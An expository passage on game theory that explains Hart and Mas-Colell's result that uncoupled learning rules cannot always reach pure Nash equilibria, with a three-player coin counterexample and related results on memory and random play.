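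1. Suppose such a rule exists, and player i's strategy at some profile is their only best response.
2. Change the other players' payoffs so that each gets 1 for their current strategy and 0 for any other. The profile is now the only equilibrium, so play must settle there. Player i must therefore stay put whenever play is at this profile.
3. Player i's rule can't depend on the other players' payoffs, so i must also stay put there in the original game.

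The rest of the proof is a game with three players in a ring, each of whom shows heads, tails or the edge of a coin. If nobody shows the edge, each player gets 4 for differing from the player before them and 0 for matching. If one player shows the edge, that player gets 1, and the other two get 3 each if they differ and 2 each if they match. If two players show the edge, everyone gets 0, and if all three do, everyone gets 6. The only pure equilibrium is for all three to show the edge.

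Suppose play starts at heads, tails, heads. Players 2 and 3 are each playing their only best response, so only player 1 can move. If player 1 switches to tails, only player 2 can move, and player 2 is in the same situation player 1 was in. If player 1 switches to the edge, players 2 and 3 get 3 each and would get less from any other choice, so again only player 1 can move. At most one player ever shows the edge, and play never reaches the equilibrium.

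The counterexample doesn't contradict the results on random games. Best-response dynamics in which each player updates with a fixed probability each period meets all three conditions, and Johnston and colleagues show that it reaches an equilibrium in all but an exponentially small share of games that have an equilibrium and enough players. The counterexample requires a closed set of profiles in which only one player can gain at a time. In a random game with ten players and two strategies each, only about 1% of profiles have exactly one player who can gain, and a closed set of them is far rarer.

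The theorem also has an exception for two-player games without ties. In Hart and Mas-Colell's rule for this case, a player who is playing a best response stays put, and any other player picks a strategy at random. Suppose the column player is not playing a best response. With some probability, the column player picks the equilibrium column while the row player stays put. The row player is then either playing the equilibrium row or not playing a best response, and in the second case may pick the equilibrium row next. Play under this rule reaches the equilibrium even in the Inner Diamond, where best responses can cycle forever.

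A rule that uses the last two periods of play can lead players to a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. Each player repeats their strategy if no one changed strategy between those two periods and their own strategy is a best response. Otherwise they choose at random. An equilibrium played twice in a row is played forever, while play eventually moves away from any other profile. Hart and Mas-Colell describe this as a random search combined with a test. They also report Aniol Llorente's result that a one-period memory is enough for one player if all the others remember two periods.

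In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2003), Hart and Mas-Colell had already proved that uncoupled rules can fail when players adjust continuously and without randomness. Johnston and colleagues credit Jaggard, Lutz, Schapira and Wright with extending the 2006 theorem to games of almost any size with three or more players. Babichenko proved in 2012 that if players see only their own payoffs and their own past choices, no rule makes play settle at a pure equilibrium in every game without ties that has one, however long the players' memory. But Young found a rule that uses the same limited information and keeps play at a pure equilibrium most of the time in every such game. Its players never stop experimenting, so they occasionally leave the equilibrium and have to find one again.
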